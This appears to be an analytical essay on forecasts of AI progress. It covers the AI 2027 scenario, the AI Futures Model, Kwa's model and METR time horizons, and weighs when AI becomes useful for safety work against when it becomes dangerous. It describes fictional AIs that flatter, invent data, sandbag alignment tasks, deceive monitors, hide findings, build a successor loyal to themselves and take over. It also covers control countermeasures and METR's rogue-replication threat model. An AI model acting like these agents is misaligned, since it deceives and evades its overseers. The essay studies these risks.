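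The speed-ups are also guesses. A superhuman coder might make coding itself 100 times as fast, but limited computing power would still slow research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how far faster coding would help a company use its chips better, for example by giving them all to one urgent project at a time or by catching bugs before an experiment starts. They multiplied their estimates to get 5.8x and settled on 5x.

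The same method of multiplying guesses gave 417x for a superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 rejected this as too high and preferred two estimates of about 25x based on small, informal surveys, one with eight respondents. If the method fails this badly here, it only weakly supports the 5x estimate for the previous milestone.

Some critics argue that work AI can't accelerate must cap the speed-up. If that work takes 10% of researchers' time, they say, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments, so that researchers learn more from each one. This is a good answer to a strict cap of ten, but the larger speed-ups then depend on AI having much better research judgement than any person.

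### OpenBrain's systems

AI 2027 compares Agent-1, in early 2026, to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and later versions make it twice as fast. Agent-2, in January 2027, makes it three times as fast. Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at building and running experiments, but its judgement about what to study only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist.

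Agent-3 and Agent-4 come next, six months apart.

| | Agent-3, March 2027 | Agent-4, September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Superhuman at coding, weaker at choosing research | Better than any human at AI research |
| Copies | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Thinking speed | 30x human | About 50x human |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress | 4x at first | About 50x |
| Conduct | Flatters people and covers up failures | Sabotages alignment work and plans a successor loyal to itself |

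Both systems are misaligned, meaning neither has properly absorbed the goals and rules OpenBrain wrote for it. Agent-3 lies to get better ratings, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. But it has no long-term plan against the company, and as a monitor it helps expose Agent-4.

Most of the difference comes from the quality of Agent-4's thinking, rather than from extra copies and speed. Together, copies and speed give Agent-4 about 2.5 times as much thinking time as Agent-3, but its speed-up is more than 12 times as large as Agent-3's was in March. Agent-4's internal reasoning is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people, and Agent-4 can make itself look good to its monitor.

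Agent-4 starts plotting against its makers when it knows as little as people do about how AI goals work, so deep self-understanding can't be what turns it against them. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute its motives to training, which mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 comes to like succeeding and pushing AI research forward, and to treat everything else as an annoying constraint. It needs only to notice that obedience gets in its way, whereas Rogero expected an AI to discover a conflict with its makers by studying its own goals.

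### Where the two thresholds fall

Agent-3 is the natural candidate for the usefulness threshold. Its copies do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, and by June most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully to research.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 is close to the danger threshold, though it can't simply seize the world in September 2027. It doesn't try to escape, because staying put and seeming loyal will get it the job of designing Agent-5. It also runs the company's cybersecurity. Its research ability and the trust people have placed in it together make it dangerous.

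On this reading, the window lasts about six months and closes once AI can do all of AI research. Greenblatt estimated a 25% risk of AI takeover at about that capability level if nothing is done to mitigate it. Lesser dangers come earlier in the scenario. If Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to copy itself and survive, and a cheaper version of Agent-3 could help terrorists build biological weapons.

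Kokotajlo and colleagues side with those who think an AI can take over by getting people to work for it, without first needing robots. In their scenario, Agent-5 wins officials' trust, and in 2028 it directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control, about two and a half years before AI kills nearly everyone.

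### Two votes and two endings

Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 may have been deliberately doing them badly. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of ten company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

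In one ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. To do this, Agent-4 must first solve its own version of the alignment problem, as Carlsmith expects a rogue AI would have to. It can do much of this work in the open, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 is so similar to aligning Agent-5 to OpenBrain's rules.

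In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Outside experts join the alignment team and ask the same questions of isolated copies saved in different weeks. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after the team finds that it has mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and has hidden this from them.

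Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it has to think in readable English, so it can't plot unnoticed. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for the latest Agent-4. Researchers use it as a testbed, train many misaligned models and read their thoughts to see what went wrong. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

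Agent-4 is equally capable in both endings when the committee meets, and two changed votes would be enough to switch the ending. The outcomes differ because of the countermeasures. Readable reasoning and isolated copies let people safely get work out of a system about as strong as a superhuman AI researcher, which considerably widens the window. But the company has to catch Agent-4 first, and AI 2027 considers it very plausible that a real company would not.

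### Why Agent-3 can't align Agent-4

Although Agent-3 is very useful and isn't plotting, it fails to help OpenBrain align its successor because neither people nor Agent-3 can tell whether its alignment research is any good.

In AI 2027, Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning problems, where researchers can check its answers and train it accordingly. On harder questions, it gives the answers people want to hear. When staff ask about the race to build stronger AI, it answers that there are some serious theoretical concerns but that current methods seem to be working so far. This sounds balanced and gives no one a reason to stop. People also can't keep up with checking its work, because they need several days to verify what it does in one.

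In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that OpenBrain can run alignment experiments quickly but is short of human judgement. It has about ten alignment researchers with access to the secret project, and it can't rely on Agent-3 to tell solutions that work from ones that only appear to. The company ended up with Agent-4 partly because it trusted Agent-3's research too much.

Capabilities research has less of this problem, because researchers can easily check whether a new training method raises test scores. An AI can therefore be far above the usefulness threshold for building its successor but below the one for making that successor safe. Agent-3 does help with safety work that has a clear result, such as the noise test. An AI company that measures only how much AI speeds up its research could think it is inside the window before AI can do the most important safety work.

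AI 2027 is a story, and it didn't have to make Agent-3 a flatterer. A slightly different but equally skilled Agent-3 that admitted when it didn't know whether a method worked might have been much more helpful.

### Criticisms of the timelines forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a separate supplement, gives the argument for a superhuman coder by March 2027. It uses two methods. The first extrapolates the growth of AI time horizons to the length a superhuman coder would need. The second estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, then adds time for what those problems leave out, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median arrival date of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028. A group of professional forecasters gave 2033.

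The weakest part of the time-horizon method is the shape of its curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Their reasons were that horizons had been growing faster since 2024 and that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

But if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, *infinitely many* doublings take only

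$$\frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. Lifland's median requirement was a horizon of ten years, which is about 16 doublings from the 15 minutes of early 2025 and would take 37 months. Starting from 15 *seconds* would delay the result by less than four months, whereas on an ordinary exponential it would add more than two years. A forecast that depends so little on how good AI is today is hard to defend as an extrapolation from data.

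The code that accounted for AI speeding up research on the way to the milestone also contained a mistake. For example, if AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the speed-up halfway should have been 1.87x, but the code gave 3.06x. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged the error and estimated that it had moved the model's median by about nine months.

Lifland had already responded to feedback in May 2025 by moving his medians from 2027 to 2029 for the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 for the other method. That December, the team added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, which they consider unavoidable with so little evidence. They also replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later, in large part because it assumed smaller speed-ups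 before that point.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since also conceded, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that using time horizons for this purpose has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon corresponds to fully automated coding or whether any finite horizon does.

### How reality has compared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

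OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 had predicted for the leading company. The best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

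Time horizons were harder to grade because the team's original graph contained an error. Actual progress was 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

The speed-up of AI research lagged far behind the prediction, mainly because AI 2027 had overestimated it at the start. The blog Second Thoughts raised this as a problem for the overall grade. An AI 2027 author replied that the low score measured the speed-up's growth rather than its size, and that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction while company valuations had caught up.

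By August, the AI 2027 team estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI. China merges its AI projects in the scenario but had not done so in reality. The team also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, has by mid-2026, because neither company was secure against its own AI agents. If they are right about security, real countermeasures are weaker than those in the scenario, and AI could become dangerous at a lower capability level.

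Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's November report on Anthropic that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, making algorithmic progress four times as fast roughly doubles the speed of overall progress. By that rule, 1.7x overall corresponds to about 3.4x for algorithmic progress, which falls between the scenario's figures for Agent-2 in January 2027 and Agent-3 in March. Even in the team's most aggressive model from three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. However, outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

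## Quantitative models of the gap between automated coding and superintelligence

The AI Futures Model, which the AI 2027 team released in December 2025, is the model that put the chance of such a large speed-up at less than 4%. It simulates research at a leading AI company to estimate when the company's AI would pass a series of milestones, from doing all the coding to far surpassing people at almost everything. Some of its inputs come from data, and the rest are guesses. The team's members guess differently, so they publish separate forecasts.

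### The three stages

The first stage, which covers coding, starts by extending the growth of AI time horizons until they reach the length a fully automatic coder would need. Each forecaster has to guess that length. The model then slows the growth to allow for a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff. It also speeds the growth up to account for AI's help with research and any tendency for each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last.

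The second stage tracks what the team calls "research taste", which is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This skill matters because a company whose AI does all its coding can still run the wrong experiments. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.

In the third stage, human researchers are obsolete and AIs design their own successors. In some simulations, AI then reaches superintelligence in months. In others, self-improvement stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company acquires more chips.

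The same equations run through all three stages. The model measures capability by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, $S$. Efficiency grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \times T \times X,$$

where $T$ is research judgement, $X$ is the rate at which the company gets through experiments, and $\beta$ is how quickly new improvements become harder to find. $X$ depends on both coding labour and chips, and a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. Extra coders also help less than faster ones. A hundred times as many coders are worth about as much as the same coders working ten times as fast.

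In the model, the company replaces every researcher whose judgement is worse than the AI's. Average judgement therefore rises slowly while AI displaces only the weakest staff, and quickly once it has overtaken them all. By default, the model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher does, and it extends the same curve beyond the human range. An AI three times as far above the median would get $3.7^3 \approx 51$ times as much. There is no data for this part of the curve, because no known researcher has been that good.

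### What each milestone requires

AI Futures Project gives each milestone a loose description and a more exact test. The tests imagine dropping the AI into the present day.

| Milestone | Loose description | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replaces a company's whole coding staff | Using 5% of the company's computing power, is as productive alone as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Makes all human researchers unnecessary | Is also as good at research judgement, using 1% of computing power, as a staff made up entirely of researchers like the best one |
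| TED-AI | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| ASI | Is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Does the same, at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

The automated coder is a lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to run fast and in many copies. It resembles Cotra's idea of parity, applied to coding, because the company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. A reader objected that no company faces this choice, so people could argue for a long time about whether AI had reached the milestone. The reply conceded this weakness and asked for a better idea.

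The test for TED-AI looks easier to meet than its description, because an AI could replace most remote workers without being as good as the top expert in each of their fields.

The last two rows have a bigger problem. The model simulates coding and AI research, but not how AI would learn law, medicine or diplomacy. It assumes that AI reaches TED-AI once its research judgement exceeds the best human researcher's by a certain amount, which the forecaster guesses. The team calls this step from research ability to general ability very rough.

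Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that many people who expect slow progress disagree with exactly this step. They think AI will need data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. If they are right, an AI could be the world's best machine learning researcher and remain a poor negotiator for years. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research can't settle the disagreement, because both sides could expect that speedup.

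### A forecast from coding uplift

The model's first stage depends heavily on how users interpret time horizons. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs an 80% time horizon of one year, while Lifland thinks it needs 125 years. According to AI Futures Project, replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's delays the automated coder's predicted arrival by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. The delay is this short only because the model makes later doublings of the time horizon faster. Thomas Kwa warns in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing only the parameter that controls this effect can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

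In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues therefore added a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the gain (uplift minus 1) and assume it doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 that August and expected the gain to double every five months, drawing on staff surveys, a trial and other researchers' estimates. His target for an automated coder was an uplift of 20. The full model gives 32, but he thought the true figure would be somewhat lower, since companies can also use AI for tasks it does less efficiently than people. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

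$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 4.25 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 4.25 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}.$$

That gives an automated coder in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Target of 32 instead of 20 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months instead of 5 | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
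| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The choice of target hardly affects the forecast, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. The forecast is very sensitive to the present uplift if that is close to 1. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and a forecaster who accepted that figure would have to wait more than four doublings to reach Kokotajlo's starting point.

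A steady doubling time is a simplification. In the full model, the gain grows faster as AI approaches the milestone, because the last tasks that people still do limit how much the engineers can get done. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so at some capability level AI can do all the coding. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always have a few tasks left.

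The team's third method extrapolates revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the team admits that its members may have been subconsciously inclined to confirm their existing beliefs.

### How long the gap lasts

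In December 2025 Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance that ASI would follow an automated coder within one year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. The model omits the possibility that AI will automate chip design and production, or much of the wider economy, which matters more over three years than over one. It also omits the chance that a company with a huge AI workforce would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland's median estimate for the gap was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half.

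Whether AI can keep improving itself at an accelerating rate depends on two quantities. One is $\beta$ from the equation above. The other is $m$, the number of times research judgement doubles when effective compute doubles. If nothing but judgement is improving, each doubling of judgement takes

$$b = 2^{\beta/m-1}$$

times as long as the one before. When $m$ is larger than $\beta$, $b$ is below 1 and the doublings come faster and faster until AI approaches the limits of intelligence. Lifland's median values were 0.315 for $\beta$ and 0.248 for $m$, which give a $b$ of about 1.2. Each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so judgement alone would not cause an explosion. But $b$ was below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and in practice extra chips and better coding also help.

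Lifland's values are close enough to the boundary that a fairly small disagreement can change the result. He and Kokotajlo disagree most about how quickly AI's research judgement improves as effective compute grows. On the model's scale, Kokotajlo's figure is 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. If Kokotajlo adopts 2.1 and keeps his other values, his gap between automated coder and ASI grows from 1 year to 1.75 years.

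In the formula, $m$ is proportional to this parameter. If the December figures were already based on Lifland's value of 2.1, raising it to 3.0 would raise $m$ to about 0.354 and lower $b$ to about 0.93, so each doubling would take less time than the last.

The evidence for either value is thin. Lifland looked at how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on various other measures, and assumed that research judgement would behave similarly. In August he raised his figure to 2.3 because of a then-unpublished evaluation of research judgement. Kokotajlo doesn't much trust the model's estimate of when the gap starts, and he trusts its estimate of the gap's length even less.

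In the model, simulations that automate coding earlier also tend to reach superintelligence sooner afterwards. $b$ is below 0.7, roughly the figure AI 2027 had implied, in 17% of all simulations and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Anyone who expects AI to automate coding soon should therefore expect a shorter gap than the overall averages suggest. Kokotajlo is unsure about this, since companies would have far more chips to use immediately if coding were automated later.

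The team also found that its original model let every improvement take effect immediately, even though a better training method helps only after the company has spent time training a new AI with it. Correcting this in August made very short gaps less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suspected that the model had missed other such delays, and in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum gap of six months between automated coder and TED-AI.

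### The revisions of 2026

The team's forecasts moved steadily earlier during 2026. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

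METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts much more. Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's simulations that matched their estimate from the report, a 1.7x speed-up of overall progress due to AI in November 2026. In those simulations, AI's research judgement typically matches a median researcher's by September 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

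They compared this with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
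| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They estimate the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The upper end of that range implies very little time between the two milestones.

The February date deserves less weight than the others because the filter keeps a small and extreme set of runs from a model that had just made a large error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. If the parameter values were wrong, the surviving runs have better ones, but if the equations were wrong, those runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. Also requiring that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2x in May moves the date later, because it rules out runs in which the speed-up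 grew faster.

Tadepalli doubts the 1.7x itself. Anthropic may have given its researchers many more chips for experiments, which would make sense if AI had made them more productive. In Redwood Research's formula, twice the usual computing power speeds up overall progress by 1.24x without any help from AI. Doubling the pace of progress would then require speeding up research labour by about 3x, rather than the 5.3x required if computing power stays on trend. If Tadepalli is right, the filter wrongly excluded many slower simulations.

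Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Gaps measured in computing power

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model measures the gap in effective compute, rather than in months or years like the forecasts above. According to AI Futures Project, Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and defined the gap as the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of those tasks to AI that can do 100%. He set the requirement for AGI using estimates of how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain.

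As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, so the company crosses the later part of the gap more quickly than the earlier part. The size of the gap doesn't depend on how quickly the company crosses it. If the gap is a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, a company crosses it in three years if its effective compute grows tenfold each year, and in 18 months if it grows a hundredfold each year.

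This separation helps place the two thresholds, because people can agree about the size of the gap while disagreeing about the pace of progress. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and putting the new growth rates into the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This revision does not require changing the gap.

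Davidson's gap also starts much earlier than the gap between automated coder and ASI. If AI does 20% of the tasks and people concentrate on the other 80%, a company gains about as much as it would from hiring 25% more staff, which is helpful but far from transformative. AI may already be transformatively useful before an automated coder arrives.

Kwa's model allows a rough estimate of a similar distance. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and treats coding and research judgement as a single skill. The share of AI research that AI can do, $f$, depends on effective compute $E$:

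$$f = \frac{1}{1+(E_{50}/E)^{v}}.$$

Here $E_{50}$ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ is how readily extra capability turns into extra automation. People do only the tasks that remain, so the work they get done is multiplied by $1/(1-f)$, which is 100 at 99% automation. In the model, AI never quite reaches 100% automation, a deliberately cautious assumption.

Kwa guessed that getting from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, getting from 20% to 99% takes between about 8,000 and 80 billion times as much, so two guesses that both look reasonable over the shorter range differ by a factor of ten million over the longer one. At the growth rates Kwa assumed for early 2026, fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power, going from 20% to 99% would take between 3.5 and 10 years. This ignores both the acceleration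 AI itself would cause and the later slowdown in chip supply that Kwa expects.

With all its inputs combined, the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa assumed that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of the work in January 2026, so it would do a growing share for about six years while people were still needed. Safety researchers would have much longer to use such AI than under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. However, Kwa published the model nine months before METR's report and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. The model also doesn't extend to superintelligence, so it doesn't estimate how long the last part of the gap would be.

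### Why the models contain no danger threshold

These models all track chips, staff, the difficulty of research and AI's skill at it. Their milestones compare AI with human employees. Whether an AI that passes a milestone could take control also depends on countermeasures, but the models leave these out, so the simulated dates would be the same with perfect countermeasures or none.

The modellers probably could not have included danger by the same methods, which extend trends in quantities that people have measured many times, such as time horizons and revenue. There are no comparable data on AI takeovers.

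The forecasters' warnings therefore come from outside their models. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause based on a judgement about alignment and safeguards, which may well be right. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Mowshowitz considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only somewhat less likely than not, but he considers humanity passing a point of no return that year a realistic possibility but unlikely.

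The models have no term for safety research either, and AI labour in the simulations goes into making AI more capable. If a company at the automated coder milestone moved half its AI workforce to alignment, a model of this kind could estimate the delay to the next milestone, but not whether the alignment work had succeeded. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they estimate how long the gap would last if nobody tried to prolong it.

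If AI becomes transformatively useful as an automated coder and dangerous only as ASI, Kokotajlo's values give a window of about a year, or 1.75 years with Lifland's lower figure for research judgement. If it becomes dangerous as a superhuman AI researcher, the window covers only the model's second stage and is shorter. Greenblatt puts the unmitigated risk of takeover at 25% at about that level. If AI is already transformatively useful while people write some of the code, the window starts before the automated coder arrives, and the model has no milestone for when it starts.

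## Benchmarks: task time horizons as a measure of both thresholds

The AI Futures Model uses time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding, but it does not cover danger. METR, which measures the horizons, has also used them to assess danger. In 2025 it argued that OpenAI's next few models would not make certain threats feasible, because their horizons would still be too short. Time horizons are therefore one of the few measures of real AI systems that people have tied to both usefulness and danger.

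### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

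The AI then attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR counts those as failures. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the AI's 50% horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}},$$

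where $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bottom of the fraction is 2 and the AI succeeds half the time. For the 80% horizon, $(t/h)^k$ has to equal one quarter.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two points fix $k$ at about 0.82, and the curve then gives a success rate for tasks of any length.

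| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 40 hours | 10% |

These are averages over many tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon (90 minutes to 3 hours), always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

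### From an hour to a work week

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. The longest horizons at the time were about an hour. They had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with signs that they were doubling every four months towards the end of that period.

Some later results are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

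| AI model | METR's result published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h (5.3 h to 66 h) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at four months per doubling. METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, so a few long tasks had a large effect on the result. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called even its expanded task set nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

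The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. Faisal takes GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week from press reports on this update. The figure is rounded, and its uncertainty is probably still large because very long tasks are the hardest to time.

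The doubling time is easier to estimate precisely than any single horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a long-run doubling time of 196 days with both its larger task set and the old one. But the pace has not been constant. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

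Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated growth in time horizons. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was just over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours with weeks left in the year.

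*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on the times people take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about four months.

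METR may give its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that the analysis could not test for. If so, they would finish sooner than a typical expert, and the longest tasks would look shorter than they are. Horizons would then have grown faster than the chart shows.

Fithian found that progress was easy between time horizons of 2 and 30 minutes, which makes the early part of the trend look less impressive. This matters less for models whose horizons are already many hours long, because beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans.

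### Horizons too short for catastrophe

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considers two abilities that it expects an AI to need before there is much risk of a takeover. One is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with having no AI, or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other is *rogue replication*, in which an AI gets and keeps the money and computers it needs to run without human help, and avoids being shut down. If AI can do neither, METR thinks the overall risk of takeover is probably low, though it acknowledges there may be other routes.

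METR's earlier report on GPT-5 reached the same conclusion about these two threats and also assessed sabotage inside the AI company. METR left sabotage out of the later report because it had found it hard to decide which kinds should count, and because a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer. A time horizon would be a poor guide to sabotage anyway, because a skilled person might take an hour to write a subtle flaw into a training program, and the difficult part is making sure that nobody notices it.

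For the other two threats, METR estimated how long OpenAI's horizons could become within six months. It combined the uncertainty about the model's horizon with the uncertainty about how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally good model 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the results gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would be too short for either threat.

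An AI with a 20-hour horizon would fail at least half the time at longer tasks. METR's examples of such tasks include recreating a Flash video game by playing it and writing a program that keeps a language model running when hardware fails. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so the AI would also fail at more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

That matters for the tenfold speed-up because people would have to check the work. If an engineer needs ten hours to write some code and more than one hour to review and correct the AI's version, the AI can't make the engineer ten times as fast, even if it writes the code instantly. METR thought reviewing would take at least this long in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI that does nearly all the engineering with very little oversight.

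Rogue replication needs reliability for a different reason. The AI would have to keep its resources while police and fraud investigators tried to take them away, and METR's tasks have no such opponents. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when running a vending machine. A METR trial, run when horizons were about an hour, had found that using AI made experienced open-source developers little or no more productive.

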